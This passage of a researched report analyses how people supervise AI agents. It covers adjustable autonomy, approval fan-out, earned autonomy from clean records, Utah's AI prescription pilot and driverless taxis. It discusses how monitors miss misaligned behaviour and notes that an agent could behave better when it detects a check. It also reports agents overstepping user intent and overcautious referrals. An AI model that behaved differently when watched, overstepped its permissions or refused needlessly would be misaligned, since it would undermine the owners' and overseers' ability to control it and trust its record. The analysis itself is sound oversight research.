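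Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists blocking classifiers among the safeguards for internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

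The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review concerns Anthropic's internal monitoring as a whole, so it doesn't contradict the 89% that auto mode achieved on clearly dangerous commands, but it does suggest that such figures shouldn't reassure anyone about catastrophes. If the risk is low because models' capabilities are limited, p·L will rise as models improve, and the catch rate will matter much more than it does now. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes is also a poor guide to how a check would perform against a model trying to avoid it.

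Developers can respond by adding layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, which are small programs that read signals from inside the model. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. Like auto mode's two stages, the system starts with checks that need few resources and leaves more demanding ones for later. It also has the same weakness if the later layers receive only what the earlier ones flag, because they can't catch what the first layer misses. Audits of traffic that no layer has flagged can reveal such misses, and OpenAI lists audits of its internal traffic among its tests. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent,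 and can be trusted.

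## Adjustable autonomy: moving the line during a task

Auto mode and Codex's sandbox sort actions by rules that mostly stay the same throughout a task. Under adjustable autonomy, control over a decision passes between the agent and a person during the work, depending on the agent's confidence, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the person can answer in time. In a simple version of this, auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row.

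A fixed permission list doesn't change with what the agent learns during a task. Suppose the design studio lets its agent pay invoices of up to $500 from suppliers on file. The list allows a $480 invoice from a known supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, and it stops a $510 invoice that matches the contract exactly. An agent with adjustable autonomy could ask about the $480 invoice and pay the $510 one. Once the owner confirmed the new bank details, it could pay that supplier's next invoice without asking.

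The idea of degrees between manual and automatic control comes from engineering. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides everything, including whether to tell the person. The list gives no rule for choosing a level or changing it during a task. Some newer work defines levels by the user's role instead. One example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, however capable the agent is.

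### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for making the choice case by case. It describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

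In a simplified version of the rule, p is the probability that the user wants an action. Acting when the user doesn't want it costs W, failing to act when the user does want it costs M, and a question costs c and always gets a correct answer. The expected costs are then (1−p)·W for acting, p·M for doing nothing, and c for asking. Asking is best when

c/M < p < 1 − c/W

Suppose the studio's agent finishes a draft report late in the day and thinks the client may be expecting it. Sending it when the owner wanted to hold it back costs $200, and holding it back when the owner wanted to send it costs $50.

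| Cost of a question | Do nothing if p is below | Ask if p is between | Send if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 2% and 99.5% | 99.5% |
| $5 | 10% | 10% and 97.5% | 97.5% |
| $20 | 40% | 40% and 90% | 90% |
| $40 | 80% | (never ask) | 80% |

The calculation is the same as in Chow's rule, except that doing nothing replaces blocking. Making questions less burdensome widens the range in which the agent asks at both ends, so more decisions go to a person. Adding an automated check has the opposite effect.

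The harm done by acting or failing to act also changes from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act even when it is less sure. The right time to ask the user also varies. Users took longer to read long emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer it.

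If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared. This was reasonable because the user could open the calendar with one click.

### When the person does not answer

Doing nothing is a much worse fallback when other people are waiting for the decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). They ran into it with Electric Elves, a system their research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each member had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The hardest decision Friday regularly faced was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday often couldn't reach them.

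In the original version, Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room because an absent user's agent had not yet received one.

The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided for itself if it got no answer within five minutes. This helped, but a time-out led one Friday to cancel the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

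The five-minute time limit failed partly because users answered much more slowly when they were away from their desks. They took five minutes on average at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume, 63% of answers from people at their desks would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% from people on handhelds. The agent would therefore usually have to decide without an answer from users who were out of the office.

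They solved this by planning a sequence of handovers in advance. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user didn't answer, keep waiting, and decide for itself only at the end. Postponing inconveniences everyone a little, but it gives the user more time to answer.

The planner compares sequences by expected utility. If Friday asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

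∫₀ᵀ P(t)·(Q_u − W(t)) dt + S(T)·(Q_a − W(T))

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by T. Q_u and Q_a are the expected values of a decision by the user and by the agent, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the last term covers the cases where Friday has to decide.

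Friday should take control back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the user decide. Suppose five colleagues are waiting, at 78 cents a minute each. Waiting for a user at a desk costs $19.50 on average, and waiting for one on a handheld costs $234. If the cost per minute and the chance of an answer each minute stay constant, the expected remaining wait does too, so if the question was worth asking, it stays worth waiting for the answer. But in a meeting room, each extra minute costs more than the last, and most good sequences end with the agent deciding.

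The researchers calculated the value of several sequences using rough estimates of the costs and response times.

| Situation | Agent decides alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

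The enormous negative numbers come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign means much. In the other columns, asking is worth a lot when the user can answer quickly and nothing when the user is away and many people are waiting. Buying time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time is unnecessary if an answer is very likely and wasted if it is very unlikely.

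Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that after the switch to planned sequences, no agent repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier versions. For most users, about half of all meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. The users belonged to the group that built the system, so the results are encouraging but weaker evidence than a controlled test would give. Some users began arriving early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

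In experiments on the planner, agents made more decisions alone when the penalty for handing over control was higher, as Horvitz's thresholds would predict. They acted most independently when the penalty for postponing was very low or very high, and asked more often when it was moderate. Presumably an agent that can postpone with almost no penalty does so instead of asking, and one that faces a high penalty has to decide before an answer arrives.

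A deployer doesn't always need a full planner. For choosing a presenter at research meetings, where the stakes and response patterns hardly varied, three lines of code closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the planner did. Planning is worthwhile when the person's availability or the harm from delay changes a lot from one decision to the next.

### An agent that has to volunteer for oversight

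In Scerri and colleagues' approach, designers had to estimate how good each decision-maker was and how quickly people would answer. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent and its overseer instead learn when to involve each other. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A layer added on top chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the person independently chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

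| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The top right cell is the most important one. If the agent does not ask, the person cannot override it, however closely the person is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model work where forcing an intervention would be too costly or impossible. In this report's terms, the rule removes live monitoring and leaves only prior approval, which the agent has to request.

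Their main theorem is that when an agent gains by acting instead of asking at some point, the person does not lose by it. This holds if the person gets no separate benefit from being asked and the game is a Markov potential game, in which one shared function reflects every gain that either side makes by changing its own behaviour. Both conditions are met if the agent and the person have identical rewards, but then the theorem is trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other.

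If the person's and the agent's rewards differ even slightly, the guarantee weakens quickly. When each side's private reward is at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1−γ), where γ is the factor by which the game discounts each later step. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that is 40, nearly as much as the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in the researchers' simulation. This is a worst case, but a deployer can't assume that an agent's interests match the owner's to within a fraction of a percent.

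A second theorem assumes that both sides receive identical rewards, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any combination of their behaviours is completely safe, one of the safe combinations has the lowest possible oversight penalty, and neither side can reduce that penalty by changing its behaviour alone while staying safe. This is close to true by definition. The designer still has the difficult task of specifying, for every situation, which actions are unsafe.

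The simulation used a grid of 10 by 12 squares. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava at three places on its route. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Training reduced the rate of violations from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing from about 50% of steps to 28.2%. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.2 for asking and overseeing combined. If one ignores the detour, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.4%, so the break-even rule supports frequent asking.

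The other experiment used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without specifying which guests or for how long. On 30 tasks it had not trained on, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The descriptions did not label any steps as risky, so the model had to infer the risk from the text.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from an easy version of the problem. A second language model played the person, and the risky steps had a 70% to 95% chance of harm if nobody intervened, while the safe ones had none. The studio's payments, with a 1% chance of harm, would fall between the two. If the agent asked at the same rates when only 100 of 10,000 actions were risky, it would ask about 99 risky actions and 386 safe ones, so four out of five questions would be unnecessary. That would still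 be far better than reviewing all 10,000 actions.

### A warning that nobody would act on

In the Oversight Game, both sides know everything about the situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) instead models a situation where only the agent knows whether its proposed action is safe, and only the person knows how much each outcome matters.

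In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so would approve the grab because its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The robot expects that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

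Lowering the cost of supervision doesn't fix this. Overseeing is already free in the example, and the operator would still approve if asking were free too. The problem disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the operator can then treat the question as a warning. That understanding is worth 96 per grab, averaged over sound and faulty shelves.

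The operator will ignore the robot's questions if it asks about too many sound shelves. This operator steps in only if the chance of a hazard is above about 34%, so if 1% of shelves were faulty, the robot could ask about no more than about 2% of the sound ones. The agents in Overman and Bayati's office tasks asked at 3.9% of safe steps, so an operator with these payoffs would ignore them. A robot that could say "the bracket is bent" would not have this problem. Real agents can usually explain themselves, but the operator then has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

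Tong also considers repeated rounds. The operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can ask even when it expects to be ignored, so that the operator takes its next question seriously. The paper contains no experiment, but it identifies a harm from needless questions beyond the money spent on a reviewer's time.

### How experienced users share control

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how control moves in ordinary use of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

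Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. It isn't proof that experienced users catch more. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users simply had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The data end in early 2026, before auto mode became the default, so they describe people who had to choose to give up manual approval. (How far a deployer should loosen supervision as an agent builds up a record over months is a separate question.)

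The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Most of these stops had little to do with danger. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, gathered diagnostic information or test results in 21%, needed a vague request clarified in 13%, and lacked a password or other access in 12%. It asked for approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%.

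A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at about 400,000 sessions and found a similar division of labour. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, ranging from about 5 when the user was a novice at the task to 12 when the user was an expert. Experts' instructions therefore leave more actions to other forms of supervision.

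Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these as upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one, so involvement can drop even where more is at stake.

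### How many agents one person can supervise

If agents work alone most of the time, one person can supervise several. Robotics researchers, notably Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person spends on the agent each time they attend to it. While the person attends to one agent, NT/IT others can be working.

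Suppose each of the studio's agents works for four minutes and then needs an approval. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a decision took 16.3 seconds with the plain prompt, so one person could supervise about 15 agents. With the screen that linked the relevant evidence, a decision took 33.2 seconds, so one person could supervise 8. But people approved more than twice as many unsafe requests with the plain prompt, so they would supervise the larger group much less reliably.

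Even 8 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the agents take turns. If they stop at random times and the reviews vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 55 seconds for each review to start, even though the person is idle about a fifth of the time. Approval fatigue also sets in quickly. At 33.2 seconds per request, a reviewer who is always busy gets through 50 requests in 28 minutes, and by that point Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands.

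If the agents asked half as often, the neglect time would double to eight minutes and the fan-out with the better screen would return to 15. The studio could then have careful reviews and a large team of agents, provided the agents dropped only unnecessary questions.

### Whether an agent knows when to ask

Every design in this section except a forced question depends on someone estimating well when a person is needed, and with current AI agents the agent usually makes that estimate. If an agent asks about 60% of its harmful actions, even a perfect reviewer can catch only 60% of them. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions the agent asks about will catch 30% of the total.

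Overconfidence is costly under Horvitz's rule. When a question costs $5, the studio's agent should send the draft without asking only if it is at least 97.5% sure. If it is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, it will send the draft at an expected cost of $20 to avoid a $5 question. The agent's own calculation won't reveal the mistake, because at 99% confidence, a question costs more than it is expected to save.

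There is good evidence that agents can recognise difficulty. Claude Code asks questions more often as tasks get more complex, and Overman and Bayati's models learned to pick out obvious risks. But easy actions can also be dangerous, such as deleting the wrong database with a single command. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Its study counts the questions Claude asked, but testing whether agents ask when they should would also require counting the times they should have asked and didn't.

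Zhang and colleagues' experiment on overstepping comes closer to that test, and the agent did poorly. In more than a fifth of the runs where the agent never consulted the user, it took an action it should have asked about, and it also overstepped in some of the runs where it did consult the user. The simulated user refused every overstep the agent proposed, so in those runs the agent must have asked about something else, asked too late or ignored the answer.

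Better judgment of danger would solve only part of this problem. In Yang and colleagues' study, most of the actions that went too far broke rules the agent had never seen. The agent could not have known those actions were forbidden, but it could have noticed that "my stale job" matched several jobs and asked which one the user meant. Agents may therefore do better to ask whenever a request has more than one reasonable reading and the action is hard to undo, even when nothing seems wrong.

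A deployer can also take some of these decisions away from the agent. Electric Elves let users forbid Friday from acting alone in situations they specified, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, and the planner worked within those limits. The studio could require the agent to ask before every deletion and let it judge the rest. It should enforce this rule in the permission system, because an instruction to the agent can get lost, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval apparently did.

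## Relaxing supervision on the strength of a record

Adjustable autonomy moves control back and forth within a task. Over months, a deployer can also stop reviewing a kind of action because the agent has done it well many times. New employees usually gain freedom this way, and some official guidance recommends the same for AI agents. A record replaces a guess about p, the probability of harm, with evidence, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, especially when the harm is rare.

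### What a clean record proves

Suppose the design studio's bookkeeper has reviewed n payments and found nothing wrong. If each payment is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean payments is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate p after n clean payments is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 250 clean payments, the studio can say only that p is below about 1.2%, which doesn't rule out the 1% it originally assumed.

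The calculation also assumes that the bookkeeper notices every harmful payment. If reviewers notice only a share q of them, the bound rises to about 3/(nq). Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught harmful payments at that rate, 250 clean reviews would be compatible with a harm rate of almost 9%.

Deployers can also go wrong by counting only the latest streak. If a deployer restarts the count after every harmful payment and ends review at the first run of 250 clean ones, even a poor agent will pass eventually. An agent with a 1% harm rate needs about 1,130 payments on average to produce such a run. By then it will have made about 11 harmful payments, so its full record is 11 in 1,130, not 0 in 250.

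The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a deployer who only wants the lowest average cost could reasonably use a milder estimate. If the deployer starts by treating every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after 250 clean actions is 1 in 252, or 0.4%, about a third of the bound. But that starting assumption is hard to defend for any particular agent, and the bound doesn't require one about which harm rates are likely.

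### When the record is long enough to stop reviewing

Leaving out false alarms, the break-even rule justifies a review when its cost c is below p·q·L. A clean record of n reviews limits p·q, the rate at which reviewers find harm, to about 3/n. Review can therefore stop once 3L/n is below c, which means

n > 3L/c

| Action | Loss if harmful | Clean reviews needed at $1 each | At $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
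| File edit | $5 | 15 | 150 |
| Payment | $1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Deletion | $50,000 | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |

The studio needs a longer record when reviews are cheaper, because a cheaper review is still worth doing at a lower harm rate. The total cost of building the record, n times c, is 3L whatever a review costs, so the studio has to spend about $3,000 on reviews that find nothing before it can justify no longer reviewing payments. A company that makes a million payments a year will recover that quickly, but a small studio may never make 3,000 payments with the same agent.

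Deployers should be suspicious of this formula because the catch rate has dropped out of it. A reviewer who never looks at anything will also produce 3,000 clean reviews. The studio would be right to stop paying for those reviews, since they achieve nothing, but it would have learned nothing about the agent and shouldn't raise the payment limit because of them.

For rare disasters, the clean record needed to justify stopping review is impractically long. If a harmful action would cost $10 million and a review costs $1, review could stop only after 30 million clean actions. An agent that causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions has a 99.75% chance of completing its first 250 without one, so a clean start is almost no evidence of safety. A deployer who wants to leave such actions unchecked needs some other justification, such as a backup or a limit on what the agent can access.

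### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

Utah is testing earned autonomy for prescription renewals. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled renewals of nearly 200 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the prescription with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

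Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch in January that doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, was looser and required advance review for the first 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a medical journal commentary, described the safeguard the same way in March. The state has since changed the rule to roughly what Medical Economics reported. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office has to approve the move.

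The change matters statistically because 250 patients spread over nearly 200 drugs works out to little more than one per drug. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the pooled record would contain five of them, and five renewals without harm would rule out only harm rates above 45%. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and mental health drugs. If those classes are the groups, doctors will now review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

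After the first phase, the system may send renewals straight to the pharmacy. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients in the second phase, then 5–10% of renewals each month in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which doesn't match the agreement. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a doctor at any stage.

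If a doctor's review costs $5 (an invented figure), 250 clean renewals would justify ending review only if a harmful renewal cost less than about $420. After 1,250 clean renewals, that limit would rise to about $2,100. A drug interaction that puts somebody in hospital costs far more than either amount, so the state is right to keep sampling in the third phase.

Utah set a clearer test for a second company, Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Requiring a level of agreement is better than requiring only a number of cases, because a company can't pass just by processing enough patients. But a system that falls short of the 98% standard could still pass the first stage by chance, since four disagreements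 in 250 would be enough to pass and are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor looked at these cases and thought the renewal was fine in most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

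The 97% is the less informative number because a second doctor reviewed only the disputed renewals, and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor would presumably have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and covered only a small sample. They judged the cases from information that the AI had gathered, so they couldn't easily tell if it hadn't asked about something relevant.

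But a disagreement can be harmless. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors differ on 9% of renewals, even a perfect system would fail a 98% agreement test, and a deployer who treated agreement as a measure of safety would never relax supervision. The state had the disagreements rated for medical risk. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports that all the ratings fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". It also reports no serious safety incidents, although an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses.

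The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals, or almost 9% of all requests, too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that it isn't "rushing" to reduce this overcaution. That seems wise, since a needless referral takes some of a doctor's time, while a missed referral could hurt a patient.

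Doctors' organisations have objected to the pilot from the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program. The American College of Physicians argues that renewals are often more complicated than they look, and that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. It opposes any renewal without a doctor's review at the time. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five-member board overseeing the program had AI specialists but no doctors.

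The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the program was already operating safely because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board and started an independent evaluation. It also removed two drugs from the list, one of them the heart drug flecainide.

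In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but seven months after the launch doctors were still approving every one. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the state. The state deserves credit for the slow pace, but as a result the pilot has not yet produced any evidence about what happens when renewals go out without a doctor's approval.

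### Mistakes that reviewers have already corrected

The state's reply to the medical board is a good argument about the first phase but a poor one about the third, when the system runs without the doctors. The absence of serious incidents while doctors approve every renewal reflects the system and the doctors together.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking. If an agent is right a share σ of the time and reviewers catch and correct a share k of its errors, the share of correct output is

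σ + (1−σ)·k

In Azevedo's example, an agent's success rate, estimated from its record, is 66.7%, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The finished work is then 66.7% + 33.3% × 0.7 = 90% right. A manager who sees only the finished work will think the agent itself is right 90% of the time and may well decide that it no longer needs reviewers. Without them, a third of the finished work would be wrong.

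Azevedo's remedy is to base an agent's freedom on its performance before any correction. This means logging each of the agent's first attempts and what the reviewer did with it. Utah's agreement does something similar by requiring Doctronic to report every month how often doctors agreed with the system's approvals and denials. The rate of agreement is much more useful than the number of patients harmed.

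Counting corrections understates the agent's error rate, because reviewers miss some errors. In the example, they correct 23.3% of the agent's output, so a manager who subtracts only the corrections will conclude that the agent is right 76.7% of the time, when the true figure is 66.7%. To find the true error rate, the manager has to divide the corrected share by the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch (23.3% / 0.7 = 33.3%). One way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors, like the fake targets that Becker and colleagues mixed into their images.

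A manager who knows the raw figure can also work out how much review to keep. If the studio were content with output that is 80% right, its reviewers would have to look at a share of the work equal to

(0.80 − 0.667) / (0.333 × 0.7) = 57%

So the studio can relax supervision of this agent somewhat, but by far less than the 90% suggests. If the studio wanted 95%, the same formula would put the share above 100%, meaning that no amount of review by these people would be enough. In such a case, Azevedo advises against delegating the work until the studio has a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

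### Taking the safety driver out of the car

Among AI systems that can kill people, driverless taxis have had their supervision relaxed the furthest on the strength of a record. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public, so a company has to build a record at one stage before it moves to the next. Waymo began offering the public rides without safety drivers around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to many other cities.

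Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. This is the 3/n bound again, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, which was less than half that distance but plenty for comparing less serious crashes, which happen far more often. Companies removed the safety drivers long before anyone could have settled the question about deaths from the record alone.

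People still supervise the cars remotely. Assistants respond when a car signals for help, for example at a blocked lane, but they don't steer. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In 2023 its rival Cruise had one for every 15 to 20.

A ratio like Waymo's depends on cars needing help at different times. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at once. The requests piled up, and cars sat stopped in the streets until the company suspended the service. A deployer who sets the number of reviewers by how much review an agent needs in ordinary months could face a similar backlog.

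Regulators can quickly withdraw a permission that a company has earned, as they did with Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The regulator cited the danger to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. The company took all its driverless cars off the road, resumed driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel, and lost its funding from General Motors that December.

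Nobody had learned from millions of driverless miles what the car would do with a person underneath it, because the situation hadn't come up. The accusation of misrepresentation was arguably more damaging, since regulators rely on companies to report most of the record. The rules for Utah's care pathway pilots, in which AI systems treat conditions such as mild acne, set out in advance what triggers this sort of reversal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything.

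### Random checks after review ends

A deployer who stops reviewing also stops learning. Azevedo models this with a record in which old evidence loses its relevance. If reviewers observe the agent at rate η, old observations fade at rate δ, the agent's true success rate is s, and the deployer would assume σ₀ without any evidence, then the success rate that the record supports settles at

(η·s + δ·σ₀) / (η + δ)

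With η = 10, δ = 2, s = 80% and a cautious σ₀ of zero, this gives the 66.7% in the masking example. If the deployer then reviews a tenth as many actions, η falls to 1 and the supported rate drops to 27%, although the agent is exactly as good as before. With a σ₀ of 50%, the rate would drop from 75% to 60%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show an awkward feature of earned autonomy, which is that reviewing fewer of the agent's actions weakens the evidence that justified its autonomy.

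Random spot checks still provide some evidence of how an agent is performing after supervision is relaxed. If a deployer checks a random share s of actions and reviewers notice a share q of the harmful ones they check, an agent that goes wrong will take on average 1/(s·q) harmful actions before somebody catches one. Utah plans to check 5–10% of renewals in its third phase, which means an average of 10 to 20 harmful renewals if reviewers notice every harmful one they check, or 20 to 40 if they notice half. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable safeguard if a couple of dozen failures would be tolerable, but a bad one if even a single failure would not be.

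The best share to check depends on the review cost, though less steeply than one might expect. Say an agent goes wrong once in every M actions, perhaps after a faulty update, and keeps doing harm until a spot check catches it. Reviews then cost s·c·M over that period and the harm costs about L/(s·q). The sum is lowest when

s = √(L / (q·c·M))

If each payment is $1,000, a review costs $1 and has a 50% chance of catching a failure, and one such failure occurs in every 100,000 payments, the deployer should check about 14% of payments. If the price of a review falls to 25 cents, the best share only doubles, to 28%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the price.

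The checks have to be unpredictable as well. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) examined American air quality monitors that took a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the government published in advance. Zou used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days in the same places from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on the monitored days. The gap was widest when an area risked breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped arrange the temporary improvement.

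A gap of 1.6% is small, and an AI agent has no federal penalty to avoid. But the study covers thousands of separate polluters who had to coordinate to produce even that gap. A single agent needs only a sign that an action is being checked, such as a test account or a reviewer who always works on Fridays. The people around the agent have motives too. A vendor that chooses which cases to submit for review, or knows when the sample will be drawn, can look better than it is even if the software does nothing wrong. The deployer should draw the sample itself, at random, after the agent has acted.

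### When an update should restart the record

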